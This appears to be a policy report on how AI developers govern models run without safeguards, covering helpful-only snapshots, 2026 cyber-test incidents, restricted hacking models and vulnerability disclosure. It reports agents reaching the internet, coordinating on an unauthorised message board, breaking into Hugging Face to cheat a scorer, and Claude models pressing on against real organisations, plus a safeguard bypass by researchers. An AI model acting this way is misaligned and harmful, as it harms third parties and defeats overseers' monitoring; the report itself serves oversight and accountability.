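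Wallace and colleagues address what happened to the altered gpt-oss in one sentence: "We do not release the MFT [malicious fine-tuning] model weights from this paper." In the model card, OpenAI also describes the altered versions as ones "which we are not releasing". Both statements would be true whether OpenAI deleted the altered versions or kept them. The released weights take up about 65 gigabytes, so an altered copy in the same format would fit on a memory stick and would not be hard to keep or steal.

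### A partial list from two documents

The paper and the model card also mention other models in passing. In total, the two documents mention at least seven versions whose refusals OpenAI had removed or not yet added.

| Version | What OpenAI used it for |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, helpful-only | Comparison with the ordinary and altered versions |
| gpt-oss-120b, with extra biology training | Estimating the worst case in biology |
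| gpt-oss-120b, with extra hacking training | Estimating the worst case in hacking |
| o3, helpful-only | Estimating what an attacker could get from a closed model |
| o4-mini, with refusals trained away | Checking whether removing biology data from gpt-oss's training had weakened it |
| ChatGPT agent, helpful-only | Named only as an example of the method |
| o1-preview, before safeguards | Marking answers to the long biology questions |

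OpenAI used a version of o1-preview without safeguards to grade other models' answers, presumably because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens can't grade answers about them. This version had itself been the subject of earlier tests. If its exemption from safeguards had expired when those tests finished, OpenAI would have had to extend the exemption or find another grader.

An auditor could begin a completeness test by looking in OpenAI's register for each of the seven, and for a deletion record for any that no longer exist.

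### Who may approve, keep or delete them

Anthropic has published a fairly full account of who decides what safeguards a release needs. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams ran the tests and wrote a report, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's frontier safety framework, then made the decision with the chief executive. The helpful-only snapshots are a source of evidence in this procedure, but Anthropic's account does not cover who authorised them, who could use them or what happened to them afterwards.

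OpenAI's account also describes how it tested its altered gpt-oss models but not how it stored them. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and agreed that the altered gpt-oss had not reached the "High" danger level. OpenAI consulted METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations between them. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The recommendations OpenAI lists are about how to run and report the tests, which is what it had asked for advice on.

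The companies' frameworks cover some models that are kept internal. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite two provisions in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Anthropic's risk reports are to include internally deployed models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models. OpenAI's framework applies to any internal "agentic" system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that represents a substantial advance in capability.

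A helpful-only version of a public model fits Anthropic's wording quite well, because it helps with requests the public version refuses. It fits OpenAI's wording poorly, because removing refusals makes a model more compliant without making it much more capable. Either company could also argue that testing a model doesn't count as deploying it.

Both provisions cover which models the company has to assess, but not who may approve a version without safeguards or when it must be deleted. Because of the gap in OpenAI's framework for "High" models still in development, testing one without safeguards may not require an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI may well have stricter internal rules, but they haven't published any, so outsiders can't check whether the companies follow them.

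### What developers could publish

Charnock and colleagues offer a standard for how much a company could safely reveal about models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, including model evaluation and safety research. The definition applies whether or not the public can also use the model, so o1-preview counts when it grades other models' answers. A helpful-only snapshot that is itself being tested may not count, although the same questions would be worth asking about it.

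| Category | Examples of what Charnock and colleagues would ask | What a developer could reveal about a helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model relate to public ones, and where do its abilities differ? | The public model it comes from, and its test scores with and without safeguards |
| Usage | What tasks does it do, and for how long does it work unsupervised? | Whether staff only test it or also use it to grade answers or produce training data |
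| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply, and has anyone tried to defeat them? | Whether anyone monitors its use now that it no longer refuses |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and how often does the company review its rules? | Roughly how many people can use it, and how senior they are |

Charnock and colleagues' table has no question about who approved a version, how long the company may keep it, or whether anyone deleted it. They considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but gave this lower priority than the models' tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That makes sense for a model that writes a company's code, where most of the danger comes from what the model does. But a helpful-only model in storage is dangerous because somebody could steal it, so the number and age of copies matter much more.

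Developers have reasonable objections to publishing such details. A description of a classifier or monitoring system could help an attacker evade it, and details of model families and computing budgets could reveal a company's plans to competitors. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries, delaying the release of some commercially sensitive facts, and giving the rest to regulators or trusted reviewers in confidence. They note that companies already disclose more than one might expect. Anthropic, for example, has said that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

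For helpful-only models, the security objection to disclosure seems weak if the company publishes only the number of models, their purposes and their deletion dates. A thief would gain far more from knowing where the files are and which employees can open them, and those details can stay confidential. The commercial objection is stronger while a model is unannounced, because disclosing a helpful-only version would reveal that the model exists. Delaying disclosure until release would solve this, except for shelved models, which may never be released.

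Embarrassment is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential review can keep bad findings out of the newspapers but can't stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. They also mention a worry that pressure to publish will discourage companies from examining themselves closely. A register is especially open to this problem, because a company that has to publish the number of unsafeguarded models it knows about has a reason not to look for the ones it has forgotten.

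Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when the company builds and reconciles an inventory of its internal models. To account for helpful-only versions, each report would have to cover the whole period since the last one. Otherwise it could miss a version that a team made just after the previous report, used for six weeks and then deleted.

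Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would still struggle to confirm any of this without access to the company's systems, but they think developers have little incentive to lie because a written report can be held against them later. That depends on how specific the report is. If a company writes that it has four helpful-only models and will delete the oldest by March, a fifth model or a missed deadline would prove it wrong, whereas hardly anything could disprove a claim that it keeps such models "under appropriate controls".

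## Cyber tests run with safeguards switched off in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each reported that AI models under test had targeted real people or organisations. The testers wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so they had switched off safeguards that would have interfered. The models were supposed to attack only practice targets. The three published accounts make these unusually well-documented cases of a research exemption in use. OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, controlled the exemption poorly.

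### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. In July OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and on an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI meant to keep the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) off the internet and isolated from each other, but some got online on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, a day after its investigators made the connection.

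METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the research group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The internal model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover whether its safeguards had worked, so the evidence on that point comes mainly from OpenAI.

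### Who allowed it, and who was watching

OpenAI said in its July announcement that it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards because it was testing hacking ability. It had turned the classifiers off and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. It had also left out the standing instructions that tell its public models to stay within bounds, and the program that reviews risky actions before a model takes them. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it runs cyber capability tests without blocking classifiers on both internal and public models. That sounds like a standing practice, in which case nobody needed fresh permission for the July test. In its explanation, OpenAI doesn't name anyone who approved the practice or the test.

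The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not run on these tests. In another post, OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on what it considered riskiest, internal deployment and large training runs. It had apparently considered a hacking test with the classifiers off less risky than employees' everyday coding.

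OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers for the measurement. It checked afterwards and found that the classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so the test could hardly have run with them on. But a monitor that only alerts a human would not have lowered the models' scores, so OpenAI had no comparable reason to turn off monitoring. The phrase "intentionally not enabled" blurs this difference by covering both safeguards.

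OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may overstate the warning time, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Even so, a day's warning would probably have been enough to stop the test.

The standing instructions are a less clear case. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Some of that software might also change how well a model hacks, so a tester could have a reason to leave it out. The reason for leaving out an instruction to attack only the assigned target is much less obvious, because the test is meant to measure attacks on that target.

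### Three chances to stop

In late May, during training runs on the same research systems, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service. This time the responders took the service offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again the next day.

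Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of them. But the on-call staff were watching a test meant to make models behave like hackers, so signs of hacking didn't prove that anything had gone wrong. They needed to know what the test was allowed to do. OpenAI doesn't describe any document where they could have looked this up, or name the person who approved the restart on 7 July.

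OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the internal model. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 29 July they found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) from the same family, still available but little used, and shut it down too. By then the company had called in outside security experts, and teams from across the business were working on the incident. A routine inventory would probably miss more than a search with those resources did. OpenAI has kept the model, but says it has since moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

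OpenAI also changed its description of the model, from a "pre-release model" on 21 July to an internal prototype it had never intended to release a week later. The change may be just a correction, but it matters to an auditor because many safety rules start to apply only when a company prepares a model for release.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. They went through 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. In six of them, a version of Claude had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest cases were in April.

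Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test systems, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic restricts, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

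These models still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. But Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that come with its public versions. A register of helpful-only models would have missed all three. Anthropic thinks the missing safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

Anthropic defends testing without safeguards as a way to measure what a model can do, the usual justification, but adds that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". That condition is sensible, but nobody made sure it was met. Containment failed in April, and nobody noticed until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed either. Anthropic admits that carefully checking the internet connections before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

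In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told something false about where they were. That is partly fair, but in a later assessment Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Anyone who had approved the original tests because the models passed those audits would have been relying on checks that missed the problem. Anthropic has since added a test that uses a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permissible solution.

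### A government tester's exemption

Between 25 and 28 July the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the UK government, ran hacking challenges on seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, according to Scientific American, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

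The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that both models also had their classifiers deliberately switched off. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of staff discovering the activity. That hour excludes any time the agents were active before the discovery.

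The institute recorded problems in about 1 in 12 runs, compared with roughly 1 in 23,500 for Anthropic. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the tests were set up and what was counted. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into somebody's systems. The institute might well have had no cases that met Anthropic's standard, and Anthropic's total of six could be higher if it were counted the institute's way.

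A government tester doesn't sell the model, so it has less reason than the developer to play down a bad result. But its involvement also splits the exemption into two decisions, one to remove the model's classifiers and another to connect the test to the internet. The developer might reasonably agree to the first assuming the test is isolated, while the tester agrees to the second assuming the model is well behaved, so somebody has to approve the two together. Anthropic and Irregular had much the same problem, except that neither knew the test was connected to the internet.

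A halt by one organisation doesn't stop the other's tests. Anthropic had suspended its cyber evaluations two days before the institute's runs began, but it didn't announce what it had found until 30 July, so the institute may not have known. OpenAI's disclosure had been public since 21 July, though, and was a good reason to reconsider live internet access. A developer that lends out a model without safeguards should record the loan in its register, along with a contact at the borrower who must be told when the developer stops its own tests.

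### Did the tests measure the right thing?

The summer's incidents support the developers' usual argument that a model's abilities have to be measured without safeguards. OpenAI learned more about its internal model's abilities from the attack on Hugging Face than it could have from an ExploitGym score, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Transformer reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a test aircraft falling on people who weren't even passengers.

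Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that, judging from the incidents, the safety tests developers publish before releasing a model may not have reflected where the models had been used. According to Gioino, Chan also said that running with "cyber safeguards off" and doing too little adversarial testing were potentially factors in some recent incidents, but he did not say which incidents.

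Chan's point is compatible with the developers' defence. A test can accurately measure a model's hacking skill without showing how it behaves when it gets stuck while working alongside many other agents over several days. OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, and those given more were more likely to join the message board. Anthropic's admission about its audits also supports Chan's point, but neither this nor the OpenAI result proves that developers' published results were generally misleading.

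ExploitGym was also a flawed measure of hacking skill. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure hacking skill, so OpenAI was running some of the riskiest parts of the test even though it could learn very little from the results. If the team had been required to justify the exemption for each task, someone might have questioned keeping those 198.

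A published score would be more useful if the developer also stated which safeguards were off, whether anyone was monitoring, whether the model could reach the internet, and how long it ran. Readers could then judge how closely the test resembled the way the company's own staff use the model, and these details would be of little help to an attacker.

### What the developers changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and at the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires its strictest security for all cyber-related work and for anything involving Astra, then its next major model. Many projects stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused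 training for the second time in three months, Gioino reports.

OpenAI's most useful reform is a new requirement that programs monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the on-call team would have approached its 27 June decision with a presumption in favor of pausing, the opposite of the one it started from. Before August, a team could run an unmonitored test without breaking any monitoring requirement that OpenAI has described. Now it would need an exception, which an auditor can ask to see.

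Anthropic, which had already stopped its cyber evaluations, also suspended some riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of August, the company had resumed its in-house cyber tests and most of that training, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* noted that Anthropic had given no date for restarting the external tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the new controls, which include a system that blocks a model and alerts the people in charge as soon as the model gets online or tries to leave its test environment. That system would have caught the misconfiguration in April, but it would not have helped the UK institute, which wanted its agents online.

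OpenAI's August plan and Anthropic's July plan are mostly about better security and monitoring, and neither requires a written, time-limited exemption for a test without safeguards. OpenAI's plan comes close in two places. It allows some research projects to use a controlled route to the internet "only on a case-by-case basis". This implies that somebody decides each case, but OpenAI doesn't say who, or how long the permission lasts. OpenAI also promises to clarify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It is right to identify these people, but their powers begin only after something has gone wrong.

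OpenAI's September guidelines on safety documents for training runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, could have been relevant to the July attack, because OpenAI found that its internal model had become more inclined during training to cheat and to probe its surroundings. But the attack happened in an evaluation, which a requirement for training runs would not cover. And a safety case explains why a run is safe enough to continue, rather than recording who allowed a team to work without a safeguard and until when.

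A written exemption for the ExploitGym runs could have fit on one page. It could have named the two models, an approver from outside the team and an end date a week or two away. It could have allowed the team to switch off the classifiers but not the monitoring, with permission lapsing at once if agents got online or began communicating with each other. When the on-call staff traced the alert of 27 June to ExploitGym, they also found that agents were using a message board. If they had had such an exemption to consult, they would have known that the test had to stop.

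## Restricted cyber models and the software flaws they find

A developer whose model is good at hacking has to guard both the model and the flaws it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic considered the first version of Claude Mythos too dangerous to sell to the public. By October an independent security researcher with a paid subscription could apply to use a newer version. Reducing the number of unfixed flaws has been harder. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them.

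### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) used an early snapshot of Mythos Preview to search for flaws in open-source software during the six weeks of internal use before it announced the model on 7 April. By then, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple search method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read and experiment. It returned either nothing or a bug report with code demonstrating the flaw. They also asked it to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several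 hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so the exploits would not have worked on their own against an ordinary user.

Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer can end up with a hacking model without anyone deciding to make one. A rule requiring approval before training a model to hack would probably not have applied to Mythos.

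Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that models this capable would need safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs before any general release. Meanwhile, defenders could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added 150 more groups in 15 countries but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

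Anthropic selected organisations roughly by how much damage an attack on them could do. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is a sensible way to choose whom to protect first, but it doesn't measure how well an organisation would protect the model. Outsiders also couldn't check the members against the criterion, because Anthropic hadn't published a list of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, and that Anthropic had no date for a formal application scheme.

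On the reported breach in April, Anthropic confirmed to CBS News only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that its own systems were compromised. This is not enough information to judge the access controls.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. Anthropic therefore withheld mostly a way of running the model, and a register that listed only underlying models would not have shown the difference between the two products.

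Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both products. The German broadcaster DW reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic responds in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it names the models, so others can repeat the comparison.

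Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both products. Mythos 5, the product with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because Anthropic knew who its Mythos customers were and could restore access to only some of them.

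OpenAI also faced government limits that month. Axios reported that it was already vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them its stronger cyber tools. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Both companies wanted clearer rules. Neither could have worked out from a published standard whether its model would be restricted.

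### Who qualifies now

Anthropic introduced a formal three-tier scheme on 6 October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Proof of identity and a description of the security work |
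| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Proof of expertise, such as a testing accreditation or staff certifications |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |

The US government helps review applications for the top tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is enough time to verify an applicant's identity but not to look far into their history. But the model still has safeguards at the Defense Access tier, and Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working).

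In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026), Anthropic says that when deciding whether to refuse an organisation access, it considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand that access over. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on.

Existing Glasswing members went straight into the top tier, Specialized Access, and needed no new approval for current models. This is hard to reconcile with the new criteria. Anthropic had chosen those members for defensive work, and under its current guidance most critical infrastructure organisations working on defence do not need Specialized Access. Some members may well qualify, but new applicants have to show that the lower tier is inadequate, and existing members did not. Old permissions often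 survive a change of rules this way, so an exemption register should record which rules an approver applied.

Some of the security requirements are also easier to check than others. Organisations attest that they carry out background checks, for example. The user limit is easier to enforce because, on Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds it loses its special access until it complies.

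Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. However, organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with no data retained. They may have good reasons for the exemption, such as confidential code, but an investigator who suspected misuse would have fewer records to examine. These customers therefore belong under a separate heading in the exemption register.

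### How many flaws Anthropic has

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 "candidates", meaning crashes or suspected flaws, whether or not anyone has checked them. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic or its partners had reported 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without that review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

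About 4,100 confirmed findings had therefore not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, so fewer still needed reporting. Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting to be reported because it and its partners lack the capacity. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither externally reviewed nor directly reported. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not apply to the rest, because the programme prioritises the most serious findings.

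Even the unchecked candidate flaws would be useful to a thief. Someone with a capable model could test them in bulk, as Anthropic does, without having to consider how many reports a volunteer maintainer can read.

The dashboard also covers only open-source projects, so it excludes any flaws Carlini and colleagues found in closed-source software. It excludes flaws found by Glasswing partners, who keep their own findings. Anthropic's terms at first required partners to keep these inside the programme. In May the company began allowing partners to share them with outsiders, including regulators and open-source maintainers, if they followed responsible disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* notes that members of Congress had worried that the restrictions could hinder defence more widely. This worry was reasonable,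 because a flaw in shared software affects everyone who uses it, including organisations outside the programme.

### Deadlines, and what stays secret until a fix

Anthropic follows the custom of reporting flaws privately, with a 90-day disclosure deadline for those reported before 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws reported from that date onwards.

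| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Publish details after 30 days, or once a fix is out if that is sooner |
| Any other flaw | Publish details after 45 days, or once a fix is out if that is sooner |
| Maintainer is making progress on a fix | Allow 14 more days on request |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Aim for disclosure in 7 days, with 7 more if the maintainer needs them |
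| Maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days | Bring in an outside coordinator, then publish on schedule |
| A fix is available | Usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details |

The last delay gives users time to install the fix. Attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed, and Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could write exploits from public information about a fix. But full instructions would make an attack even easier.

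Whether shorter deadlines make people safer depends on how quickly maintainers can work. A long deadline gives a thief, or another finder, more time to use the flaw, but a short one may mean the details come out before there is a fix. Only about one in eight of the reported flaws had a fix by November, so many could become public before they are fixed. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending large batches. It has also offered $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help open-source maintainers with security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

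A more serious weakness is that the deadline is counted from the day Anthropic sends the report. Until then, the company commits only to notifying maintainers "as soon as possible", so a confirmed flaw could wait in the queue for a year without missing any deadline. If a second deadline were counted from the day someone confirms the flaw, a person would at least have to explain the delay.

OpenAI has also had a published policy on reporting flaws in other organisations' software since OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025).

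### What a hash fixes, and what it leaves open

Anthropic can't publish the unpatched flaws it has found to prove that it has them, so it publishes hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, in this case calculated from a document. Even a tiny change to the document produces a very different hash. For example, SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

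Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a photo program crashes when it opens a picture with no title. That day, it writes a page about the flaw, calculates the page's hash and posts only the hash online. In May, once a fix is out, the company publishes the page. Anyone can then recalculate the hash. If it matches the posted one, the company had that exact page by 1 March, because nobody knows a practical way to write a different page with the same hash.

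Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes on 7 April, covering reports and exploits for browsers, operating systems and other software. Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a document containing the project's name, a technical description and the steps for reproducing the flaw. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity once it has sent the report, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. The same method could work for an exemption register, but outsiders could guess short entries. If an entry said only "four helpful-only models", an outsider could hash the same phrase with "three", "four" and "five" and see which matched. To prevent this, the company would need to add a long random string to the entry before hashing it, and keep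 the string secret until it revealed the rest.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the hash was calculated or first listed. An outsider who wants firm proof of a date therefore needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day.

Hashes do not show that the list is complete. The ledger's 7,349 entries cover findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while the dashboard counts 37,966 candidates. If Anthropic left a flaw out, every other hash would still be correct. Hashes also do not show who has read a document, or how many people have, because reading a document does not change its hash. Until a document is published, its hash cannot show whether it contains anything useful, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files behind their hashes "could be empty".

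Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which makes it harder to drop an awkward entry quietly. But it can mark an entry as withdrawn, and if it does so before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only the hash and date. It may withdraw an entry for ordinary reasons, such as a duplicate or a correction that changes the hash. A company could also use the label to hide a flaw, and only someone with access to the underlying document could tell.

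In June the security company VulnCheck used the ledger to check whether Anthropic keeps its deadlines. It counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed within the 90-day limit, and 168 more that would reach the limit within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allows it to extend deadlines, so the ten may not have broken the policy. If the ledger marked each extension, without naming the project, readers could tell a decision to wait from a missed deadline.

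### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government also has to decide what to do with undisclosed flaws, but it may want to keep some for spying or police work. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter dates from November 2017. The process applies to government agencies, not to companies.

An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a board of officials from across the government, including intelligence agencies and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and how much harm could follow. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and considers the effects on business and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret.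 If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

Much of the criticism concerns the exceptions. An agreement with a partner, or a sensitive operation, can keep a flaw out of the normal process, and the details are in a classified annex. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid an outside party for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. If a purchase contract can keep a flaw out of review, an agency that wants to avoid review has an incentive to buy flaws on those terms. Critics also object that the National Security Agency, which benefits from secret flaws, runs the process's secretariat, and that a president can change the process because it rests on executive policy.

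Anthropic's policy is stricter in one respect, because it has no procedure for keeping a flaw in order to use it. But the government's process applies before anyone has told the software's maker about a flaw, a period Anthropic's deadlines don't cover. Anthropic could adopt the government's periodic review for confirmed flaws it hasn't reported, perhaps monthly rather than yearly because its models find flaws so quickly. Government agencies also have to tell the board how many flaws they have excepted from the process.

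The company and government systems for handling software flaws may soon overlap. In its June commitments, Anthropic promised to join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, created by an executive order of 2 June. The commitment doesn't specify whether agencies would see the flaws Anthropic finds before a fix exists, or whether they could keep any for their own use.

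## Hazardous biological, chemical and nuclear data

Information about a poison or pathogen can stay dangerous for decades, so a 90-day disclosure deadline like the one for software flaws is little help in deciding how to handle it. Microsoft researchers who used AI to redesign toxins entrusted their data to an outside nonprofit. A small drug company whose software proposed thousands of possible poisons kept the list on its own server. Anthropic found a way to detect conversations about nuclear weapons without the US government handing over the secrets behind the warning signs.

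### Microsoft's redesigned toxins

Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids. Their order determines the protein's shape and, to a large extent, what it does. A scientist who wants a new protein usually has a specialist company make the DNA that encodes it. These companies check the customer, and they check the order mostly by looking for similarity to natural toxins and pathogens.

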